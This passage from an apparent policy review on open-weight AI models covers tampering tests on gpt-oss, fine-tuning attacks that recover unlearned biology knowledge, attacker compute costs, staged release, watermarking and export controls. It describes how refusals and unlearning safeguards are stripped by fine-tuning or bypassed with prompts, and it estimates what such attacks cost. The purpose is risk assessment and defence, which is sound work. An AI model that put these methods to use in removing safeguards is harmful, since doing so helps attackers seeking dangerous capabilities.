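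OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already decided that o3, one of its hosted models, fell below that level, so o3 served as a point of comparison.

| Biology test | Experts' score | Modified gpt-oss |
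|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the experts |

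The modified model was therefore good at answering questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, a skill closer to what someone in a laboratory would need. Wallace and colleagues found that it beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge and did worse than o3 on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final version of gpt-oss rather than a nearly final one, puts o3 first on the practical knowledge test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the two models about equal on average.

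Training for hacking achieved much less. On professional-level puzzles from security competitions, the modified model's score was within the margin of error of the original's and three percentage points below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security.

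The model's score rose slowly with repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of open-source code could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either area. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

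Outside reviewers had some influence on the tests. The evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang read a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. One result was the test based on unpublished protocols, which a model could not have memorised from the internet.

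The study may still have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets, gave the models fairly simple tools, and did not retrain gpt-oss on the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

### A baseline that moved

OpenAI's second conclusion depended on which other models it compared gpt-oss with. At first it mainly used DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than R1-0528 on average, even when R1-0528 could browse the web. Partway through the process, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its own comparison and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss.

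Including these rivals was reasonable, since anyone could already download them. But the same gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier. OpenAI also chose the rivals, the tests and the meaning of "significantly". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that such comparisons lack a stable reference point because developers assume different attackers. Two companies may therefore appear to measure the same added risk when they have made different assumptions about the attacker.

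Wallace and colleagues warn that if each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, a series of releases could make open-weight models dangerous without any single release looking significant. They therefore recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

One flaw in the comparison worked against OpenAI. The company did not have the capacity to retrain every rival model, so it tested a modified gpt-oss against unmodified rivals, using prompts to get around their refusals where necessary. The rivals could probably have scored higher after similar training. If so, gpt-oss's lead was smaller than it seemed.

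The comparison with o3 does not account for OpenAI's ability to monitor o3's users and ban them. A slightly less capable model that nobody monitors could be more useful to an attacker, so a lower score than o3's does not establish that gpt-oss posed less risk.

### Finding hidden abilities

Tampering tests can also reveal abilities that ordinary testing misses. Testers usually look for prompts that get a model to do something harmful, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Che and colleagues note that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Someone else may therefore find a prompt that produces worse behaviour than any the testers found.

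The researchers tested whether fine-tuning would give a more cautious estimate than prompting of how much suppressed knowledge could be recovered from a model. They used 65 versions of one Llama 3 model, in which unlearning had suppressed knowledge of biology to varying degrees. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt-based attack that it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 versions. A developer that fine-tunes a model and recovers little dangerous knowledge therefore has some reason to expect that prompts will not recover much more, though there were exceptions.

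How quickly a model recovers knowledge during fine-tuning helps to show whether that knowledge was suppressed or missing. With six of the eight unlearning methods, one step of fine-tuning on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points. Those 64 examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. A long attack is harder to interpret, because a model that does well after thousands of steps on biology papers may have learned the subject from them.

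This makes tampering tests useful to companies that only host their models. Their users also search for harmful prompts, and anyone who stole the weights could modify them. However, all the models in these experiments were derived from one Llama model with 8 billion weights. Che and colleagues also tested nine models trained in different ways to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning again tended to succeed more often than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one predicted success with the other.

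### Few developers publish the results

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most downloaded text model that each of ten leading organisations released between January and October 2025. In these documents, six developers mentioned curating training data for safety, but only OpenAI reported tampering tests. The researchers found no such tests in the documentation for image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. A developer may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot rely on results they have not seen.

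A later review suggests that reporting remained poor. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's four proposed evaluation criteria, and most met none. Kimi K3 and Ergo came out after the review ended.

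Developers also say little about which attackers they are trying to guard against. Zhang looked at the safety policies of 12 companies in April 2026. One, the start-up Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. Most of the fuller descriptions came from companies known mainly for closed models. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which release the weights of capable models, had largely not published any.

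### What resistance costs an attacker

A cost in dollars is easier to interpret than a number of fine-tuning steps. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, a weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weight takes about four more operations, which makes six in total.

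The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights and withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The computation for that attack is

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, can carry out about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. At that speed, the attack takes 31,000 seconds, or about 8.6 hours. If an H100 costs $3 per hour to rent, the attack costs about $26, roughly half of what Maiwald and colleagues estimated.

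Training the original model on 550 billion tokens would cost about $47,000 at the same price. The attack therefore needs only about 0.05% of the computation that went into the model:

(3 × 10⁸) / (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.0005

The $26 covers a single run by someone who already has suitable text and knows which settings to use. A real attacker would probably need several attempts. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack in TamperBench, and 40 runs of this size would cost about $1,000. The models also withstood this amount of training, so defeating them completely might take more training.

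The cost figure also leaves out the work of obtaining good data. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data is a serious obstacle in practice.

Many larger models are mixture-of-experts models, for which *N* in the formula counts only the weights the model uses for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights but uses 5.1 billion per token, so fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens takes less computation than fine-tuning the much smaller model in *Deep Ignorance*. But the attacker's hardware still has to hold all 117 billion weights, and training a model takes considerably more memory than running it.

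Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it needs much more memory. Even compressed to half a byte each, the weights occupy 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any training began. Renting those processors at $3 per hour each would cost $54 per hour. A small criminal group could pay that, but it would also need someone who could make 18 or more processors train one model together.

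OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker than the one in this calculation. Its larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or about $6.3 million at $3 per hour. The upper end of a seven-figure budget would therefore cover the computing needed to train a similar model from scratch, though not the data, staff and failed experiments. Cost estimates are most useful to regulators when they come with their assumptions, because $26 and $6 million are both defensible for different attackers.

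### Why test results expire

A model's weights stay the same after release, but people get better at using them. They develop new ways to fine-tune models and better software for connecting them to tools, and they can let a model work on a problem for longer. Zhang cites UK AI Security Institute research from 2026 that found models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more tokens. Earlier tests with lower token limits had therefore underestimated what attackers could do with the same models.

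OpenAI's results could go out of date in the same way. Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, such as having it propose several next steps and pick the best. None raised its score by more than four percentage points. This is good evidence about the methods they tried in 2025, but it can't rule out an improvement from methods nobody had thought of then.

The tests and models used for comparison also go out of date. A score below o3's was more reassuring when o3 was among the strongest models available. By August 2025, OpenAI had stopped reporting results on school-level hacking puzzles because they had become too easy to be much use for measuring risk. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The company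 expected that the next level of risk might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out with existing tests.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the copies people already have if a later test gives a worrying result, so it needs to leave a margin for better methods when it decides whether to publish. Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Repeating the tests on old models every year with the latest methods would at least show how quickly the results change.

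### Scaling the tests to the risk

A study like OpenAI's would be an unreasonable burden for a university that wants to release a small translation model. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out how regulators could decide how much testing to require. Several of them work for the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They start from the EU's legal principle of proportionality, under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It is necessary if any less burdensome test would provide less information, and balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

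They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so testing could stop there. Success would be only weak evidence of danger, because real attackers don't get such hints. The regulator could then require a more realistic and expensive test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

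This approach needs an adjustment for open-weight models. A model can fail an inexpensive test by refusing to answer, as gpt-oss did on the questions about biological threats, and such a failure is no reason to stop testing. The first round should therefore use a version that doesn't refuse. If that version clearly lacks the relevant ability, the developer could stop. If it does well, the developer would then train it for the dangerous task and test it again, involving outside experts for the most capable models.

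Mougan and colleagues would also consider a developer's size and how widely it plans to distribute a model. These factors can conflict, since a small company can publish a very capable model. Mougan and colleagues accept that the law also requires precaution, and they give considerable weight to continuing tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They do not settle how to weigh the value of a test's information against its burden, which is the hardest part of the decision.

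Paskov and colleagues apply proportionality to open-weight models. They argue that existing evaluation practices, which developers mostly designed for closed models, do not account for the distinct risks of open weights. Patricia Paskov contributed to both papers, so their agreement is not independent support for the idea.

Testers also have to decide how hard to attack the model. Zhang proposes that they first write down what kind of attacker they are imitating, and offers a taxonomy with six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, which for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

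Zhang based these levels partly on what real attackers have spent. Nearly all of the 40 terrorist plots in a study of Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Most of the plotters could have afforded 40 fine-tuning runs at $26 each, but very few could have paid for an effort as large as the one OpenAI simulated.

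The taxonomy can also change what testers measure. A test designed for a "moderately capable" attacker could miss the ways a model would help two of Zhang's example attackers. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and spends several months on a plan. A model would add little to this student's knowledge of biology, so testers should measure how much it helps with planning. The other is a group of five criminals who know how to build software around an AI model but know little about their target. For them, testers should measure how well the model supplies the missing knowledge.

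No developer could test for every possible attacker, since the levels can be combined in 12,500 ways. Zhang does not report using the taxonomy in an evaluation. The evidence behind some levels is also limited. Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases used for the time scale recorded how long the planning took.

Zhang describes the microbiology student as having little technical skill, but the student could download a model that somebody more skilled had already modified. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore assess what the student could do with their own knowledge, money and equipment and the best modified version that anyone is likely to publish.

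## Controls outside the weights: staged release, locked hardware, hosting and tracing

A developer whose tests give a worrying result can still delay the release or withhold part of the model. Once the weights are public, most of the remaining controls belong to the websites that distribute models, the companies that rent out processors and the governments that regulate both. These controls can substantially limit ordinary users and companies, but they have much less effect on a determined attacker, who needs only one copy of the weights and enough hardware to run it.

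### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer opens a model to more people in steps and publishes the weights last. It might begin with a few security researchers and then let the public use the model through a hosted service. Until it publishes the weights, it can monitor how people use the model, strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release. In an early example from 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

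The clearest recent example of staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because it had become better than planned at finding security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access and opened an API. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, later than Z.ai had originally promised. By Z.ai's figures, the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, compared with 77.2 for its predecessor and 83.8 for Claude Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, though the best closed models were still better at that kind of task.

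Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of good practice, but Z.ai staff helped write their framework. Two weeks may be long enough for security companies to fix some of the flaws a new model finds, but it is a short time to learn how criminals would use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Restrictions on an open-weight model have to be temporary because they end when the developer publishes the weights.

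Watching early users also gives an incomplete picture. People may behave well if they know a company can read their requests, and an attacker who expects the weights in two weeks has good reason to wait. A developer could learn more by letting early users fine-tune the model through an API. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would then usually want to accept harmful training data too, since the purpose is to see what people will do with the open weights. The developer would still see only what people were willing to try while being watched.

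Few developers seem to use staged access, or at least few write about it. The 2025 documentation that Casper and colleagues reviewed did not mention it. This may be changing. Thinking Machines, an American company, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it uses staged releases and supports defenders. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. A gap like this only works as a safeguard if the company is prepared to cancel the release, which is hard after promising customers a date.

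### Models that users cannot fully run

A developer could also release most of a model but keep something that users need to run it. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways of doing this. They treat all three as steps towards a full release, because a model that people cannot run independently is not open-weight in the usual sense.

The first is to split the model so that the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest. This keeps the developer involved in every request, but it is slow because the two computers have to exchange data for each token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, the exchanges add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. Most research on split models has aimed to fit large models onto small devices or to keep users' data private from the developer, so researchers know less about how well the layers hidden from the user would withstand an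 attack.

When a developer withholds some of a model's layers, an attacker can try to reconstruct them or train a substitute, which is easy if the hidden part is small. Nobody has measured well how much harder this gets as the model grows or as a larger share of it stays hidden. A cautious developer would therefore keep many layers on its own server, but the model would then offer users few of the benefits of open weights.

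The second way is to lock the weights to certified hardware. Tse and colleagues describe a version that encrypts the weights, so that a processor can run or modify them only after an authorised decryption step. Ordinary software already uses similar protections, but everyone who wanted to run a protected AI model would need specialised secure processors, and smaller developers might not be able to afford the infrastructure. Nobody has demonstrated the method on a frontier model. It also has to work every time, because anyone who extracted the decrypted weights could share them like any other file.

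The third is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If Enc and Dec stand for encryption and decryption, the method provides two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, such that

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

A language model's calculations are mostly additions and multiplications, which can be done on encrypted numbers, so in principle a user could run an encrypted model without seeing its weights. The developer would publish the encrypted model, but only the developer could encrypt inputs for it. Every request would then have to go through the developer, which could refuse some of them.

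The method currently needs too much computation to be used on large models. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can in practice handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion. Unless the method becomes far more efficient, regulators can't expect anyone to use it on the models that worry them most.

### Licences

A licence can still change what companies do with a model. GLM-5.3's licence shows how a developer can target the companies most likely to comply. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, anyone may run, fine-tune and build on the model. But companies that sell others access to the model, or to fine-tuning it, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if their group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

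This condition affects only a few very large cloud companies, which Z.ai could easily identify and might be able to sue. A smaller host can sell access to the same model without a review. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion weights, under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with very few conditions.

Licence restrictions on an original model also do not reliably appear on modified versions that other people upload, according to research cited by Tse and colleagues. A small company might download one of these versions in good faith and never learn that the original developer had prohibited its planned use. Clearer labelling would help that company, but it would make no difference to the operators of the applications described earlier, many of which already breach the licences of the models they run on.

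### Removal by hosting sites

Hugging Face can delete models that break its rules, but Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to identify such models reliably. Users may upload thousands of new models in a day, the models vary widely in design, and a search for suspicious words in their descriptions misses any with an innocuous name. Testing each model with a set of harmful requests would catch more of them but would cost much more.

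How quickly a site removes a dangerous model also matters. If the model were as popular as gpt-oss and the site took a week to remove it, people would have downloaded it about 700,000 times. The model might also remain on other sites, such as ModelScope in China.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* is more optimistic. It argues that a US ban on models that fail safety assessments could reach both hosting sites and the large cloud companies, which would make the banned models as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as stolen credit cards. It identifies facilities and customers outside American jurisdiction as the main enforcement gap.

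This seems right about companies. A bank or hospital would not build a service on a model its government had outlawed, and its suppliers would refuse to run it. The argument is less convincing about criminals, since plenty of people do buy stolen credit cards. A ban might still increase the effort and risk of using the model, especially for people with little technical skill, but we don't know how many of them would give up.

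### The computers needed to run a large model

Attackers who cannot run a model on their own equipment must use a company's. A company that hosts the model can monitor and ban them, but one that only rents out processors usually knows who is paying and how much computation they use, not which model they are running or what they ask it. Tse and colleagues consider customer checks and monitoring by hosting companies among the main controls left after release. The US government proposed rules requiring cloud companies to report certain foreign customers who trained large models, but the rules never took effect.

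How much attackers depend on these companies is partly a question of memory. Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is close to a trillion weights in size. It has 975 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026), and uses about 41 billion of them at a time, but the hardware has to hold them all. The memory required is roughly

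memory ≈ *N* × *b* × 1.2

where *N* is the number of weights and *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one. The factor of 1.2 follows Solaiman and colleagues, who allow about 20% extra for running a model. They put the price of an H100 processor, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, at about $25,000, and that of an H200, which has 141 gigabytes, at about $32,000. On these assumptions, Inkling would need the following:

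| Storage per weight | Memory | With H100s | With H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 2,340 GB | 30 processors, $750,000 | 17 processors, $544,000 |
| 1 byte | 1,170 GB | 15 processors, $375,000 | 9 processors, $288,000 |
| Half a byte | 585 GB | 8 processors, $200,000 | 5 processors, $160,000 |

The estimate covers processors at early 2025 prices, but not servers or electricity. Very long inputs would take more memory. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that the longest inputs to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model need another 123 gigabytes. Storing each weight in fewer bytes saves memory but can make the answers worse. The same 20% allowance raises the earlier figure for Kimi K3 from 18 H100s to 21.

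These prices would stop most individuals from buying the equipment, but renting is much cheaper. At the $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, eight H100s cost $24 an hour, or $192 for an eight-hour day. The hardware barrier is therefore useful mainly because it sends people to cloud companies, which keep payment records and can check customers' identities. A criminal might still use a false identity or a company in a country that doesn't require checks.

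Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fully fine-tune the 405-billion-weight Llama model at 3.25 terabytes, or about eight bytes per weight. At the same ratio, Inkling would need 7.8 terabytes, which would fill 98 H100s that together rent for $294 an hour. Cheaper kinds of fine-tuning need much less memory.

Smaller models weaken the hardware barrier further. Cornelißen describes GLM-5.3's hardware requirements as brutal, but gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes of memory, which three H100s would provide. Some high-end desktop computers have that much memory, though they would run the model slowly. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones. Solaiman and colleagues note that one such version of DeepSeek's R1 has only 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. A small model usually can't do everything the original can, but hardware costs limit access to a given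 level of ability only until someone builds a smaller model that has it.

### Watermarks, ancestry tests and proof of training

Researchers have also tried to make models traceable, so that someone who finds a copy can work out where it came from. A watermark in the weights is a hidden mark that identifies a model. A developer can train the model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern to the weights. In a simple version of the second method, the developer makes a secret list *k* of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each of the *n* weights. It then publishes *w* + ε*k* instead of the original weights *w*, where ε is a very small number. To check a suspected copy with weights *w*′, it calculates

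score = (1/*n*) × Σ *k*ᵢ(*w*′ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)

The score is close to ε if the copy contains the mark and close to zero if it does not. Unrelated changes push some terms up and others down, so across billions of weights they mostly cancel out. This is why a pattern too faint to affect the model's answers can still be detected.

Other watermarks mark the text a model writes. The simplest depend on special software for choosing each word, which users of an open-weight model can switch off. Researchers have therefore tried to train the marking behaviour into the weights. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which common modifications, including fine-tuning, compression and merging two models, made such marks undetectable. Patterns in the weights can be more durable, but they do not carry over to a new model trained on the marked model's answers, because the new model has different weights.

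Ancestry tests check whether two models are related, without needing a hidden mark. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models should resemble each other no more than chance would produce. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified model still strongly resembles its parent. Researchers have used such patterns to run these tests and to reconstruct family trees of models. A newer method uses only a model's answers, which could help identify the model behind a website that does not disclose it.

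Testing one pair of models takes little compute, but a collection of *n* models contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 models make about 50 million. Existing methods handle some cases poorly, such as models merged from several parents, and most were not designed to withstand deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin. If a test wrongly linked 1% of unrelated models to a parent, a search through 10,000 of them would produce about 100 false matches.

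With proof of training, a developer would produce a cryptographic proof that it trained a model the way it claims, which others could check without seeing the private training data. The developer might prove, for instance, that it had excluded a certain set of documents, which would answer some of the doubts about secret data filters. However, producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights and trillions of training examples currently takes far too much computation. It is also hard to express a rule such as "remove dangerous biology" precisely enough to prove that someone followed it.

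These methods can help with attribution. An ancestry test might catch a company that passed off a restricted model as its own, and investigators could learn which base model offenders prefer. A developer could also give each early-access partner a differently marked copy, so that a leaked file would show which partner leaked it. Tse and colleagues think that tracing makes anonymous misuse harder, even though a skilled person can defeat it.

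Tracing methods don't stop a model from running. Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file, so a watermark can identify the model but not the person using it. Investigators also need a copy of the model or some of its output to examine, and they have nothing to work with if a criminal keeps both private. The harm has often happened by the time harmful output is discovered. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation they reviewed, so regulators have little experience of how well these methods work outside research.

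### Where export controls can reach

Governments can restrict what companies send abroad, and for hosted models the effect can be abrupt. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export, and an essay by Harvard Law Review describes the legal question as unsettled. The order still cut off access to the hosted models, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded them.

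Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. These include the supply of computing power and services that help people customise models, according to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. Khawam sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves, and expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

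One legal obstacle is that American export rules exempt published material, including weights that anyone can download, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Commerce Department's January 2025 controls covered the weights of advanced closed models but not open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Congress or the department could try to change the exemption, but they might face a constitutional challenge because it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. The practical obstacle is that the strongest open-weight models come from China, so American export law does not cover their original release.

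Controls on computing power avoid both obstacles, but they mainly affect models that do not exist yet. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to any data centre that may supply computing power to Chinese companies. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites the White House as saying that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. A similar rule a year earlier might have delayed the model. The new rule cannot affect the copies people already have, and Fedasiuk expects its results to depend on enforcement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more doubtful about relying on chip controls for long, because developers learn to manage with fewer chips and a grey market is growing.

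The case for controlling customisation services is stronger for larger models. Someone can modify a small model without such a service for a few dollars. Modifying one as large as Inkling or Kimi K3 takes equipment and engineering skill that many people would have to buy. Controls on these services could therefore limit who modifies the largest models, unless companies in other countries offered the same help.

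China is better placed to control Kimi K3's successors, because it can act before its companies publish the weights. On 16 October 2026, it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that the draft covers models that meet any of several criteria, such as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would put it over the size threshold. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

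The Chinese government does not seem to want to stop open releases for now. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* reports that widely adopted open-weight models would get automatic licences, and argues that the order is meant as much for economic leverage as for safety. President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If the government later refused a licence, it could keep a model's weights from being published abroad, but it would have no more power than anyone else over weights already published.

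### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Law-abiding companies are the easiest to influence. They read licences, buy computing power under their own names and have a lot to lose if they break the law, so even a rule without technical enforcement can change what they do. For everyone else, the effect of a control depends on their skill and money. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups, and the controls above affect each group differently.

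| Group | What its members can do | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models with ready-made software | Removal from popular websites, rules set by hosted services, the cost of hardware |
| Skilled developers | Modify models that fit on a single server | The cost of hardware for the largest models, customer checks by cloud companies |
| Professional teams | Fully retrain large models and build systems around them | Customer checks when they rent many processors |
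| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's staff, data and computing power | Very little once the weights are public |

The groups also help one another, since ordinary users can run models that professional teams have modified. Website removals and customer checks are most useful when they interrupt this exchange, by making modified models harder to find or by making it harder to rent computers anonymously to run them. These measures work best for very large models, which few people can run at home. An attacker who already has a copy of a model that fits on a laptop doesn't need a website or a cloud company, and the last chance to keep the model from that person was before release.

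## How much risk a release adds

Publishing a model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. In July 2026, British government researchers found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A lag of that length may give software companies time to fix the flaws that closed models find, but it is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

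### Risk with and without the release

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open models in a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A model that gives instructions for a dangerous experiment adds little risk if anyone can find the same instructions with a search engine. They therefore wanted researchers to estimate the existing risk, and how well existing defences deal with it, before estimating how much risk open models add. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk. OpenAI later based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on a comparison of marginal risk.

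An estimate of marginal risk depends on which tools people are assumed to have without the new model. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with only the internet. The developer of a new model with the same ability could report a large marginal risk by comparing it with the internet alone, or almost none by comparing it with models released a month earlier.

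### How small steps add up

Suppose that ten companies each release a model, and each release raises the risk by 5% above the level the previous one left. The total increase is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or 63%. Every company could truthfully say that its own model made little difference. After 33 such releases, the risk would be five times the original.

One reply is that a regulator can only decide about the release it is reviewing. By the time the tenth company applies, nine models are already public, and blocking the tenth would still leave the risk 55% above where it started. Blocking it would achieve even less if a foreign competitor were about to publish an equally capable model.

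The reply is right about a single decision. But a regulator makes many such decisions, and one who approves every 5% step ends up approving the 63% increase too. The regulator can avoid this by estimating the risk on a chosen date and comparing every later release with that fixed baseline, instead of with whatever is public at the time. If the limit were 25% above the baseline, the first four releases would pass (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22) and the fifth would not (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

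A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. It favors whoever releases first, because the fifth company cannot publish a model that adds no more risk, in percentage terms, than each of the four before it. Nobody can measure the risk of a bioweapon attack to within 5% either, so in practice a regulator would have to set the limit in terms of ability, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a particular task. Marginal risk would still be useful for estimating what blocking a single release would achieve.

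### The capability lag in hacking

To estimate what the risk would be without a release, a regulator needs to know what other models can already do. Testers express this as a capability lag. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as the new open-weight one and count the months between the two release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four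 months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

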